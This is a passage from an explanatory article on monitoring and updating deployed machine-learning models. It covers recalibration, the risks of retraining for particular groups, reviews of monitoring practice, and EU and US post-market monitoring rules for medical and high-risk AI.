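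Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the model's ranking of cases by risk. Under label shift, the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If a disease's frequency rises from 10% to 20%, the overall odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so the multiplier is 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes 49%. This correction would be wrong if the disease's symptoms had also changed.

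Retraining can adapt a model to a changed relation, but it may preserve the weakness that caused the failure. In the two-feature example, if a software update reduced S's match rate from 95% to 85%, a retrained model would still follow S, because C is right only 80% of the time. The next update could reduce the model's accuracy to 50%. The operator could prevent this by removing S, which would lower accuracy by 5 points for as long as S kept matching 85% of the time. If S stays in the model, its entry should stay in the register. Either way, the operator should repeat the reliance tests before releasing the new version, because another feature could substitute for S.

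Retraining can also improve average performance while harming one group. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicted public health insurance coverage, trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 69.2% to 73.0%, but in one group the AUC fell to 41.8% (95% interval 25% to 59%). They also tried updating the model only for the people most affected by the original shift, using only the demographic features that their method had identified. This raised the AUC to 74.8% overall and 66.4% in the harmed group (95% interval 47% to 84%). The group figures are uncertain, but they are a good reason to check each group before releasing a retrained model.

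### Current practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Only two sources described monitoring for concept drift. These figures come from publications, many of them vendors' web pages, so they don't show how often operators use each method.

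The review found that detection and alerting were largely automated, while investigation still depended heavily on people. The most frequently reported difficulties were locating the cause of a fault across connected components (31 sources) and gaps in organization and skills (30 sources). Five of the seven focus groups also lacked a systematic overview of how data moved through their systems, and one team spent two weeks tracing a problem to a change in how it imported its data.

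NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It documents a lack of trusted standards, missing or delayed labels, and uncertainty about which baselines and thresholds to use, but it doesn't set requirements or measure how common these problems are. The report focuses on generative AI, although many of the problems also apply to predictive models.

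Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Monitoring rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring each device after sale and to collect and analyse data on its performance and safety throughout its lifetime. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Non-binding FDA guidance encourages them to monitor AI performance. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which allows a manufacturer to retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application for each update.

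The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and models that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Organizations that use the system must monitor it, and must suspend use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

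The Act originally set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so operators should check which date currently applies to their system. Neither the Act nor the Medical Device Regulation specifies a statistical test, a tolerance or a maximum detection delay.
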